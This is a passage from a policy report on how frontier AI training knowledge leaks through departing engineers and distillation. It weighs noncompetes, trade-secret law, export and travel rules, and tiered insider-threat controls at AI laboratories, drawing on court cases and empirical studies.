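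Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Knowledge also reaches the richest laboratories, which read the same papers and recruit from their poorer competitors. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they cannot rely on copying alone.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may give a recipient more than an engineer does. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that it can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. An engineer who brings half a year's progress provides a 1.73-fold gain. Distillation also needs little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

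But distillation transfers a model's abilities without most of the method that produced them. A model trained this way has trouble surpassing its teacher, and the recipient has to distill again when a better teacher appears. Ruth, by contrast, could help a laboratory train models that nobody has trained yet. Distillation also takes skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a good teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, so choosing and using them is a research problem of its own. An engineer who had solved that problem elsewhere could make distillation more effective, and the two routes would then reinforce each other.

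People disagree about how much each route has contributed. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, credits them with world-class researchers but says they have stayed close to the frontier through large-scale distillation and gaps in those controls. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; She Zongming, 2026) argues that Moonshot's progress refutes the idea that Chinese developers depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defenses against it. The timing does count against the most extreme version of that idea, but Moonshot could have trained the model partly on outputs collected before the defenses improved.

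A departing engineer is less valuable to a recipient that can learn some of what she knows in other ways. If publications, distillation and its own research let the recipient close the 12-month gap twice as fast as the model assumes, her knowledge would be worthless after six months, and the gain after four months would fall from 1.44 to 1.20. But if American laboratories publish less and successfully block distillation, their engineers become more valuable to anyone who still wants to learn their methods.

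### When AI systems do more of the research

AI systems now help to develop their successors, which could change every number in the model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how well AI agents do at one small research task, making a simple language model train faster. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The agents gave better value than people only for total budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. METR published these runs in July and described them as preliminary. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

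As AI systems take over more research, a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if their shares of computing power stay the same. Suppose the leader starts 12 months ahead and doubles its speed, while the recipient continues as before. A year later, the leader is 24 months ahead, measured at the recipient's pace. An engineer who left then with half of the missing know-how would bring 12 months of progress instead of six, a threefold gain instead of a 1.73-fold one.

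The acceleration may not last. Epoch AI points out that the methods that work best at large scale require ever more computing power to discover and use, so producing ideas faster may not be enough. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the process without stopping it. If recipients can also automate their research, they will find leaked methods on their own sooner. A secret that used to last a year might then last only a few months, though each month of progress would be worth more.

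Engineers may also know less about their laboratory's discoveries in the future. If AI agents run thousands of experiments and choose the best combination of settings, Ruth may remember only that the new method works. If the share she carries fell from a half to a quarter while the gap doubled from 12 to 24 months, her departure would again produce a gain of 1.73.

The knowledge would still exist, possibly in the AI agents' logs. Human researchers often do not write down why they abandoned an idea, but an agent's instructions, code and results can all go into a log. Those logs could contain the 36 failed changes that Ruth once knew from experience, with the exact settings for each. Someone who had neither worked on the experiments nor understood them could pass on this knowledge by copying the logs, as long as the recipient had AI agents that could read them.

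## Noncompetes and other limits on changing jobs

An engineer's knowledge loses value as other laboratories catch up, so her former employer could protect much of it by keeping her out of the industry for a while. Noncompetes and garden leave do this. Governments can go further and control what engineers learn, where they work and whether they travel.

### California's ban and its reach

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Google can therefore enforce a noncompete against a founder who sells it her start-up, but not against an engineer it simply hires. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints, such as one that barred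 an accountant for 18 months from serving his former clients.

Two laws that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the ban. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. Previously, an employer risked little by including one, and an engineer who did not know the law might turn down a job because of it. The section also gave employers until February 14, 2024 to tell affected staff, including many who had already left, that their noncompetes were void. Section 16600.5 extends the ban to contracts signed outside California and lets workers sue employers who try to enforce void noncompetes.

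Courts in other states do not always defer to California. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, moved to Los Angeles in 2024 to work for a competitor. He had signed a one-year noncompete governed by Massachusetts law. That September, a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order enforcing it throughout the United States, including California.

A similar conflict arose in July 2005, when Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who specialized in speech recognition, left Microsoft to run Google's new operation in China. Microsoft sued in Washington State to enforce his one-year noncompete, and Google asked a California court to void it. In September the Washington judge let Lee hire staff for Google in China but barred him, until a trial in January, from working on search and speech technology, the part of his job most likely to use Microsoft's secrets. The companies settled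 in December.

Unlike California, Florida has since 2025 let employers hold well-paid staff to noncompetes or garden leave of up to four years, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025. But most leading American AI laboratories have their headquarters in California, so their engineers can usually join a competitor the day after they quit. Their employers turn to trade-secret law instead. Procopio notes that California's state and federal courts handle more trade-secret litigation than those of any other state.

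### Barring a job because of what someone knows

Some courts will block a person from taking a job even without a noncompete. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), whose full opinion WIPO reproduces. William Redmond managed PepsiCo's California business, which brought in more than $500 million a year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo, which sued to stop him from starting.

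PepsiCo argued that Redmond knew its plans for 1995, including its prices and the markets where it would spend extra to attack competitors, and that he could not help using them when he made decisions about Gatorade. It did not claim that Quaker wanted to copy its drinks. The appeals court in Chicago agreed that unless Redmond had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets whether he meant to or not. The court compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had left, "playbook in hand", to join the opposing team before a big game.

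Lawyers call this the inevitable-disclosure doctrine. Taking a similar job at a competitor was not enough to trigger it, and the court distinguished two earlier cases in which employers had shown little more than that. Redmond had also told his bosses that he was still deciding when he had already accepted Quaker's offer, so the trial judge did not trust him to keep the secrets when his word would be the only check. The order kept him from his new job only through May 1995, about five and a half months, but permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

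The reasoning fits some AI jobs better than others. If Ruth joined a competitor to decide which pretraining experiments to fund, she could hardly forget the 36 changes that had failed at her old laboratory, but she might never need them if she were hired to repair data-loading software. The doctrine also gives an employer much of the benefit of a noncompete that the worker never agreed to and may not have been paid for. And a worker cannot tell in advance which jobs a judge will decide she is unable to do without using or disclosing her former employer's secrets.

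Employers have used the doctrine less than lawyers in 1995 expected, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. California's courts reject it. In May 2026, Texas Instruments tried a similar argument against Kannan Soundarapandian, a former vice president who had joined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The company said he could not do his new job without drawing on its confidential recipes, plans and "positive and negative know-how". Bloomberg Government's *Texas Instruments Loses Bid to Sideline Ex-VP in Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that a Texas judge let him keep working while the case went ahead. The one-page order was an early ruling and did not decide whether he or GlobalFoundries had misused confidential information.

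U.S. Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) created a federal right to sue over trade secrets but limited the orders a judge can issue. A judge may forbid actual or threatened misappropriation but may not prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. This preserves California's ban on noncompetes.

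A federal judge could keep Ruth off a project if she had emailed herself a configuration file useful to it the night before she resigned, but not if the only evidence was that she had led a pretraining team. The act leaves state law in place, so an employer in Illinois can sue under both federal and state law and ask for a *PepsiCo* order under state law. An employer in California cannot ask for such an order.

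The act's most drastic remedy, reserved for extraordinary circumstances, lets a judge have officers seize property without warning the person who holds it. A hearing must follow within seven days. The employer has to show, among other things, that the person actually possesses both the secret and the property. Seizure could recover a stolen drive before anyone copied it, but it can't recover a learning-rate schedule that Ruth remembers.

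A judge can still forbid someone from using a remembered secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes a hypothetical research engineer who knows which prompts best draw out a model's distinctive abilities, joins a competitor, and uses that knowledge to direct the competitor's distillation of the model. Even if each query were permissible, the method of choosing the queries could be a trade secret. An order against using that method would leave him free to do everything else, but his former employer would have trouble checking whether he complied.

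### The federal ban that never took effect

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide. It estimated that noncompetes covered about 30 million Americans, or one worker in five. Two commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, opposed the ban, partly because they thought Congress had never given the agency the power to issue it. They later cited the same estimate in a statement on giving up the rule.

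Federal judges in Texas and Florida sided with employers that August, shortly before the ban was due to begin. The courts' two reasons were that the rule exceeded the FTC's authority and that it was arbitrary and capricious (Orrick, 2026). The commission, by then under President Trump's appointees, voted 3–1 on September 5, 2025 to drop its appeals (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Rule Abandoned*, 2025). It removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026.

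The FTC now challenges employers one at a time. Its first target was Gateway, a pet cremation company that had required staff to sign noncompetes regardless of their pay or skills. Business Law Today's *FTC Stakes Out Its Position on Worker Noncompetes* notes that Gateway exempted only its California employees. The FTC's order released nearly 1,800 people from their noncompetes, but according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Enforcement Action Targets Broad-Based Non-Compete Agreements*, the company could keep noncompetes for directors, officers and senior employees who received them along with equity. Most engineers at AI laboratories are paid partly in equity, so an order on the same terms could leave senior engineers bound by noncompetes.

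Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes* describes the Federal Trade Commission's April 2026 action against Rollins, a large pest-control company. The commission has said it is not pursuing another national rule, according to Polsinelli's *FTC Emphasizes Case-By-Case Approach In Workshop On Noncompete Agreements* (2026). In late 2026, an American AI engineer's freedom to join a competitor therefore still depends mainly on state law.

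### Paid waiting in Britain and China

British courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. They seldom enforce one that lasts more than a year. In 2023 the government proposed a limit of three months but never enacted it. In late 2025 a new government asked for views on options that included a cap and a complete ban.

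London-based Google DeepMind uses these clauses for some of its British staff. According to press reports summarized by Chang and Hsiao in DIGITIMES (2025), the restrictions last up to six months, or a year for senior researchers, and people receive their full salary during that time. Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* describes the one-year term as less common. Google defended the terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

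A year-long noncompete can hurt a researcher's career even at full pay, because AI changes so fast that much of her expertise may be out of date when she returns. A start-up that needs someone immediately may also hire somebody else. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about how to get out of their noncompetes. He had an interest in the matter because he was recruiting for a competitor, though he would also have been an obvious person for them to ask.

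Google cannot use noncompetes to keep its researchers in California from leaving for competitors. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (August 2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, who had worked in California for decades, was leaving along with several other prominent researchers. Staff in London wondered whether Google was shifting power from their office to its headquarters in Mountain View. If Google also moves senior research jobs there, fewer of the people who know most about its models will be under noncompetes.

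China's Labor Contract Law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The employer must pay the worker every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract sets no amount, courts generally award 30% of the worker's previous average pay, and labor ministry guidelines from 2025 recommend at least half for restrictions longer than a year. A Chinese AI laboratory can therefore stop an engineer from joining a domestic competitor more easily than a Californian one can.

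| Place | Longest restriction | Must the employer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions | Does not apply |
| Florida | Four years for well-paid staff | During garden leave |
| Britain | What a court finds reasonable, seldom over a year | During garden leave |
| China | Two years | Yes, usually at least 30% of previous pay |
| Taiwan | Two years | Yes, at least half of previous pay |
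| South Korea | No fixed limit, but courts may reject or shorten two years | Not always, but courts give it weight |

Employers that must pay the people they bind with noncompetes have less reason to restrict those who know little. If a company had to pay a departing engineer half her salary for a year, it would have a reason to ask whether anything she knew would still be worth protecting at the end of that year. An employer that can impose an unpaid noncompete has no such reason and may put one in every contract.

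### What noncompetes do to jobs, pay and invention

Michigan's 1985 repeal of its ban on noncompetes provided an unusually good test of how they affect mobility. The ban dated from 1905, and legislators repealed it as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Employers had not lobbied for the change, so it was probably not a response to something already happening in Michigan's labor market.

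In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors before and after the repeal. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, and compared Michigan with other states that continued not to enforce noncompetes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The drop was larger for inventors with company-specific skills and for specialists in narrow technical fields. Many AI engineers are specialists of this kind, and some have company-specific skills.

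Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (2022), by Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, found that the ban increased job changes by 11% and the pay of newly hired workers by 4%. The paper also used employment records from 30 states to follow technology workers for eight years after they started a job. Those who started in a state with average enforcement held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started where noncompetes were unenforceable.

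For an engineer who would otherwise have earned $2 million over those eight years, 4.6% is $92,000. The percentages may be a poor guide to pay at frontier laboratories, because most of the workers in the study were not elite AI researchers, and someone with several competing offers could demand more pay before signing a noncompete. The effect on job changes may carry over better, since DeepMind's noncompetes stop people from starting a new job whatever their salary.

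As Gilson recognized, noncompetes may encourage research spending while slowing the exchange of ideas, so they could either increase or reduce innovation. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei measured the net effect in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), using every change in state enforcement between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patents granted over the next ten years by 16% to 19%.

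Johnson and colleagues found that when noncompetes became easier to enforce, publicly traded companies invested more, as defenders of noncompetes would predict, but produced fewer patents. Job changes and the number of new businesses also fell in innovative industries. The drop in patents was not limited to trivial ones. Some of it could still reflect secrecy, because companies have less need to patent inventions when their staff are less likely to leave. This matters for AI laboratories, which already keep many of their best methods secret and may not patent them at all.

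There is also evidence that noncompetes encourage riskier research. Raffaella Conti's *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?* (2014) compared inventions after Texas weakened enforcement and Florida strengthened it. Where enforcement was stricter, companies took more technical risks, and their inventions were more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. An AI laboratory might hesitate to spend $100 million testing an unusual training method if the people who ran the test could take the result to a competitor the following week.

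None of these studies measures the movement of knowledge directly. Patent citations suggest that knowledge follows engineers between companies, so it should spread more slowly when fewer engineers move. But an 8% drop in moves could reduce the spread of knowledge by much more or much less than 8%, depending on who stays. Overall, the evidence is strong that noncompetes reduce mobility and good that they lower technology workers' pay. The evidence that they reduce innovation is substantial but depends on patents. It supports Gilson's account of why California's ban helped its technology companies.

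These studies do not measure proliferation either. They cover American workers who mostly moved between American employers. An engineer who took a training recipe to a rival state's laboratory would count as one more job change, if she appeared in the data at all. If a rule reduced ordinary moves by 8%, the results would look the same whether it stopped none of the dangerous moves or most of them.

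### A year's delay at a frontier laboratory

In the simple model introduced earlier, if Ruth knows half of what a competitor 12 months behind is missing, six months of garden leave reduces the competitor's gain in effective compute from 73% to about 32%, and a full year eliminates it. If the competitor is only four months behind, four months of leave is enough, and the rest of a one-year noncompete only keeps the competitor from using her judgment. An employer that wanted to protect only its secrets would choose a period close to its lead over the companies she might join.

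Garden leave has an advantage over a lawsuit because it works equally well against leaks from files and from memory. It also stops Ruth from picking up new secrets at the office. But friends can still tell her what has happened since she left, as Chen Li-ming's former colleagues at TSMC did, and her more lasting insights will still be useful when the leave ends.

Consider a laboratory that puts 50 leavers a year on garden leave at $1 million each. It pays

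50 × $1 million = $50 million.

If just one of the engineers on leave would otherwise have given a competitor a secret that cost the laboratory $100 million, the leave pays for itself. The public benefits less, because when a secret moves between American laboratories, the second gains part of what the first loses, while the leave takes away 50 years of skilled work. The case for such a policy is stronger if the leave applies only to moves that would take a dangerous capability to someone who lacks it.

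Those moves are also the hardest to stop with a contract. A British court can order a researcher in London not to join a competitor, but it has little power over her once she lives in a country whose courts will not enforce the order. Her employer can still stop her garden-leave pay or cancel shares she has not yet received, neither of which requires a foreign court, but a laboratory that really wanted her could cover the loss.

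A noncompete can even give someone a reason to emigrate. Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that after Michigan began enforcing noncompetes, its inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. The effect was greater for inventors whose work was more influential and who collaborated more. A DeepMind researcher in London who is barred from joining a competitor for a year could similarly look for work in California, where courts are hostile to noncompetes, and Britain would then lose her permanently. The American government would see no harm in that move, but the same incentive exists when the other country is a rival.

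### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan backs up employers' own restrictions with criminal law. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to criminalize economic espionage involving "national core key technologies." The first official list, published in December 2023, had 22 technologies, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometers or below. Anyone who obtains or passes on secrets about these technologies for China or another hostile foreign force faces 5 to 12 years in prison. Using a protected secret abroad without permission is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of 10 years.

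A companion law requires people who work on these technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before visiting China, both during the job and for up to three years after they leave it. The penalty for going without permission is NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $60,000 to $300,000). The law applies even to engineers who have copied nothing and signed no noncompete, but it leaves out many people whose employers pay for their own research.

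Taiwan also investigates recruiters. In March 2025 its authorities said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally hiring Taiwanese engineers. They alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese business and recruit through it. One advantage of investigating the employer instead of waiting for a leak is that an illegal recruiting office has staff, premises and bank accounts that investigators can trace.

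The South Korean Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023) requires an organization with a national core technology to control access to it, sign confidentiality agreements and manage the turnover of specialists who handle it. The specialists may not refuse these measures without a good reason.

A second law, the *Act on Special Measures* (2022) for strategic industries, lets a company ask the government to designate employees as specialized personnel. The company can then sign contracts with them that limit their moves to similar businesses overseas and require them to report new jobs after they retire. It can also ask for their immigration records, with their consent or if there is serious concern that technology will leak abroad. In return, the law requires the government to support their careers and long-term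 employment in South Korea, and allows it to pay part of the cost.

That combination is more sensible than a restriction alone. A semiconductor engineer whose career stalls at 50 has a strong reason to accept a Chinese offer, and a good job at home removes much of that reason. But access to immigration records is a serious intrusion, especially since engineers may travel for holidays, conferences or family funerals. The records also show only that someone left the country, so Samsung could not have learned about the 12 pages of handwritten notes from Park's complete travel history.

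South Korea amended its industrial-technology law in December 2024, increasing punitive damages among other changes (Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*). Fines for leaking a national core technology overseas can now reach 6.5 billion won, or roughly $4.5 million (Asia Economy's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage*). The law firm Shin & Kim expects more disputes over employees' job moves, because a court could infer harm to a company merely from the disclosure of its technology.

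### The researcher who joined Micron

A former SK hynix researcher's move to the American chipmaker Micron shows how slowly even a supportive court can act. He had worked at the South Korean company since 2001, most recently on the design of high-bandwidth memory, in which SK hynix led the world. Asia Economy's *SK Hynix HBM Design Work 담당* reports that every year from 2015 he signed a pledge not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. When he resigned in July 2022, he signed another agreement that listed Micron among the companies he could not join.

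He became an executive at Micron's headquarters within a year, according to Asia Economy's *Never Go to OO Company or XX Corporation*. SK hynix applied for an order against him in August 2023, and a Seoul court granted it in early 2024. The court reasoned that leaked information could greatly shorten the time Micron needed to catch up, and that nobody could undo the damage. The order barred him from working for or advising any part of Micron until July 26, 2024, and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day he violated it.

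By then, 19 months of the two-year noncompete had passed. Daum's *Seoul court bans former SK hynix chip researcher* put the time remaining at about five months. Over 150 days, the largest possible penalty was

150 × 10 million won = 1.5 billion won,

or about $1.1 million. That is a lot for most engineers, but a company that expected to earn billions from high-bandwidth memory could easily pay it on his behalf. An editorial, Daum's *Protect key technology and brains*, relayed fears that SK hynix's technology had already reached Micron. Neither the court's order nor the reports on it established that he had disclosed a secret. Micron had announced volume production of its newest high-bandwidth memory just before news of the order broke, but it had been developing such chips for years.

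South Korean courts are less predictable when an engineer moves between two domestic companies. In January 2026, a Seoul court refused to bar another former SK hynix designer of high-bandwidth memory from working for Samsung. According to the law firm IPG Legal, the court found a two-year noncompete excessive and stressed that SK hynix had not paid him specifically for accepting it.

Six months later, a court in Suwon barred two former Samsung chip designers from working at SK hynix for 18 months after their resignations. Asia Economy's *Going to SK hynix?* reports that the court shortened the two-year period in their contracts but gave more weight to protecting a national core technology than to their choice of job. They had told Samsung they were leaving to study. As in Redmond's case, misleading their employer made it easier for a court to believe they could not be trusted in the new job.

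The Suwon order is hard to justify as a way to prevent proliferation, because both companies are South Korean. A leak between them would have left the country's capability unchanged or even improved it. Once a government labels a technology as vital to national security, an employer can use the label against domestic competitors as well as foreign ones. If the United States similarly designated AI training methods, an established laboratory might use the designation to keep its staff from joining an American start-up.

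### American export rules and Chinese travel limits

Under US export rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to disclosures to US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status, and it does not cover published information or fundamental research.

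If an American engineer and a Chinese citizen on a work visa both want to attend a presentation on an advanced chip design, their company may need a license to admit the Chinese engineer. If that engineer is kept out and both later join the same American competitor, the licensing rule will have protected the design only from the one who missed the talk. Because the rule limits what foreign engineers learn in the first place, it can limit what they take with them in memory as well as in files, but it applies regardless of whether they are trustworthy or where they want to work.

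Through 2025, the technologies that required a license to export to China included advanced chip design and manufacturing but not ordinary methods for training language models. In January 2025 the government adopted controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw them. A rule covering algorithmic insights would be difficult to write. Laboratories discover them every week, often cannot tell which will matter, and would have to describe each one to officials in enough detail to obtain a license.

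A rule from October 2022 affects jobs more directly. It requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before they help Chinese factories develop or produce certain advanced chips, wherever they do the work. Several suppliers immediately withdrew their American staff from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal had counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and some had to choose between their job and their legal status. The rule covers only specific work for specific recipients, and the same engineers are free to join any other employer.

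China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI workers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information soon reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to DeepSeek's parent company and could not travel freely abroad. These were press accounts of informal instructions, so the number of people affected is unknown.

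Holding an engineer's passport can stop her from reaching a country where no court will enforce her noncompete. It does not stop her from talking to a foreign visitor or sending a message. It also gives Chinese researchers working abroad reason to fear that if they go home and become important enough, they may not be able to leave again. China has spent heavily to attract these researchers back, and the travel limits make its offers less attractive.

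### The cost to foreign-born scientists

The best evidence on how scientists respond to national-security pressure comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 with the stated aim of countering Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against trade-secret theft. Many of the others involved academics accused of failing to disclose links with China. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

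Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may stay.

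Researchers who traced the affiliations on published papers counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose 75% after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The initiative cannot explain the whole increase, because the later years also overlapped with the pandemic, better funding in China and growing hostility toward Asian Americans.

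*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that Chinese graduate students also became 16% less likely to enroll in an American doctoral program between 2016 and 2019. Those who did enroll became 4% less likely to stay after graduation. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. These losses are easy to overlook because they don't involve resignations or missing files.

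These studies concern academics, and a well-paid engineer at an AI company may be harder to drive away. But American AI depends on the same population. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. A rule that made those researchers feel like suspects could do great damage even if it barred none of them from a job.

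In a hypothetical country with 10,000 foreign-born AI researchers, strict controls on them prevent ten leaks a year but cause an extra 2%, or 200 people, to emigrate. If even one in ten of those emigrants joins a rival state's laboratory, the controls have sent it 20 researchers while preventing ten leaks. Each of them also keeps working there, which is worth more to the laboratory than a single leak.

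The United States made this mistake with at least one important engineer, Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance over alleged communist ties. When he tried to leave for China, it detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. When he returned to China in 1955, his technical secrets were less current, but he could still train engineers and run a rocket program, and he led the development of China's first ballistic missiles.

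## Access controls and insider-threat programs

Noncompetes and travel rules restrict where engineers can take knowledge they already have. A laboratory can act earlier by limiting what its staff see, monitoring how they handle it, and recovering what it can when they leave. It can do this without going to court, and the controls work the same way whether a leak would help a domestic competitor or a foreign state.

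### How the controls work

Need-to-know access limits people to the information their work requires. The simplest version ties permissions to roles, so pretraining engineers can read the pretraining repository and salespeople cannot. A stricter version also checks the project, location and device, so an engineer could open her training schedule on her office computer but not on her phone in a hotel.

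Compartmentalization applies the same idea to whole areas of research. The laboratory might put its training recipe in one compartment and its data-cleaning methods in another, keep a list of the people admitted to each, and set rules for passing information between them.

Data-loss prevention software inspects emails, uploads and other transfers, and blocks or holds any that contain protected material. Behavioral monitoring compares each person's activity with their normal pattern. If an engineer who usually opens 20 documents a day opens 400 one night, many from projects she has never worked on, the system alerts a security analyst.

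Screening means checking people's backgrounds before they get access. In exit procedures, the laboratory cuts off a departing employee's accounts, collects her devices, asks her to confirm that she has kept no company data, and reminds her of her nondisclosure agreement. An insider-threat program combines screening, monitoring and exit procedures under staff whose job is to follow up on warnings.

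### What each security level asks of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange these measures into five levels, one for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures below it. To show how the levels differ, they follow one request through an imaginary company. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how well the company's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

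**Level 1** is ordinary good security, with encrypted messages, two-factor login and nondisclosure agreements that specifically cover algorithmic insights. Any employee can open the training team's repository, so the data researcher can read the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label this scenario "current best practice".

**Level 2** adds structured exit procedures, security training and protection for staff who report security problems. Managers also limit sensitive research to people who need it. For example, the head of the training team sends the data researcher a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, but not the recipe itself. This takes few resources but depends on managers' judgment.

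**Level 3** is the first level meant to stop insiders, and it requires an insider-threat program. The laboratory runs background checks on new hires in sensitive roles, monitors behavior and makes random spot checks of desks and devices. Staff may not use their own devices or, with rare exceptions, removable drives for this research. Compartments get code names, separate nondisclosure agreements and software that enforces the membership lists. The data researcher's summary now travels through a logged channel, and the transfer sets off an alert because nothing has passed between those two compartments before.

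**Level 4** extends controls to employees' private lives. Employees need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and must submit papers and some online posts for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards may search their bags as they leave. The security team analyzes building-entry logs, trips, unusual meetings and the content of messages together. It can also distribute slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who had it. The data researcher's request needs approval from two people.

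Level 4 also requires people in powerful technical roles to take vacations and rotate duties, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the usual person was hiding. But everyone who fills in learns something about the job, while compartmentalization is meant to limit how many people know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not discuss this drawback.

**Level 5** restricts the most sensitive insights to people with security clearances from a single country. They work only in secure buildings and may have to live on or next to the site. The laboratory can forbid some trips. Each person belongs to one compartment, and moving to another may require a cooling-off period. The data researcher does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator without access to the technical content passes on her question, a security officer checks the answer, and two people deliver it on physical media.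 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A laboratory can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it could protect its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

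The experts consulted for the study largely agreed on what belongs in levels 1 and 2. They also agreed that insiders and human spying are among the main threats to insights, and that compartmentalization has to be the foundation of any defense.

Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms, soundproofing and similar physical measures were worth the money, while most specialists from the intelligence community thought a laboratory needed them to keep out state attackers.

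The sharpest disagreement was over productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be very disruptive, but they differed on whether protecting the secrets was worth the disruption. That depends partly on how much it would hurt the research, which a group made up mostly of security specialists was not well placed to judge.

### Files, conversation and memory

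| Control | Files | Conversation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartments and need-to-know access | Fewer people can open each file | Staff know whom they may talk to | An engineer never learns what she was kept away from |
| Data-loss prevention | Blocks or records transfers | Covers written messages only | No effect |
| Behavioral monitoring | Reveals unusual access | At level 4, covers messages and meetings | No effect |
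| Screening | Keeps some risky people out | Same | Same, but does not change what those hired learn |
| Secure rooms and device searches | Make removal harder | Make recording and eavesdropping harder | No effect |
| Travel and relationship rules | Little effect | Limit risky contacts during the job | No effect |
| Exit procedures | Recover devices and end access | Remind the leaver of her duties | Remind the leaver of her duties |

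Compartmentalization, which limits each engineer to the information her work requires, is the only control in this section that reduces what she knows when she leaves, and it must be in place before then. The other controls limit who gets in, what they carry out, or whom they talk to. If an engineer resigns after four years, revoking her access that day stops her from learning more, but she still knows the results she has already seen.

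The simple model of an engineer's value gives an idea of the benefit. In the example with threefold yearly progress and a competitor 12 months behind, Ruth brought half of the missing know-how and raised the competitor's effective compute by 73%. If compartments had cut her share to a quarter, the gain would be

3^0.25 ≈ 1.32,

or 32%.

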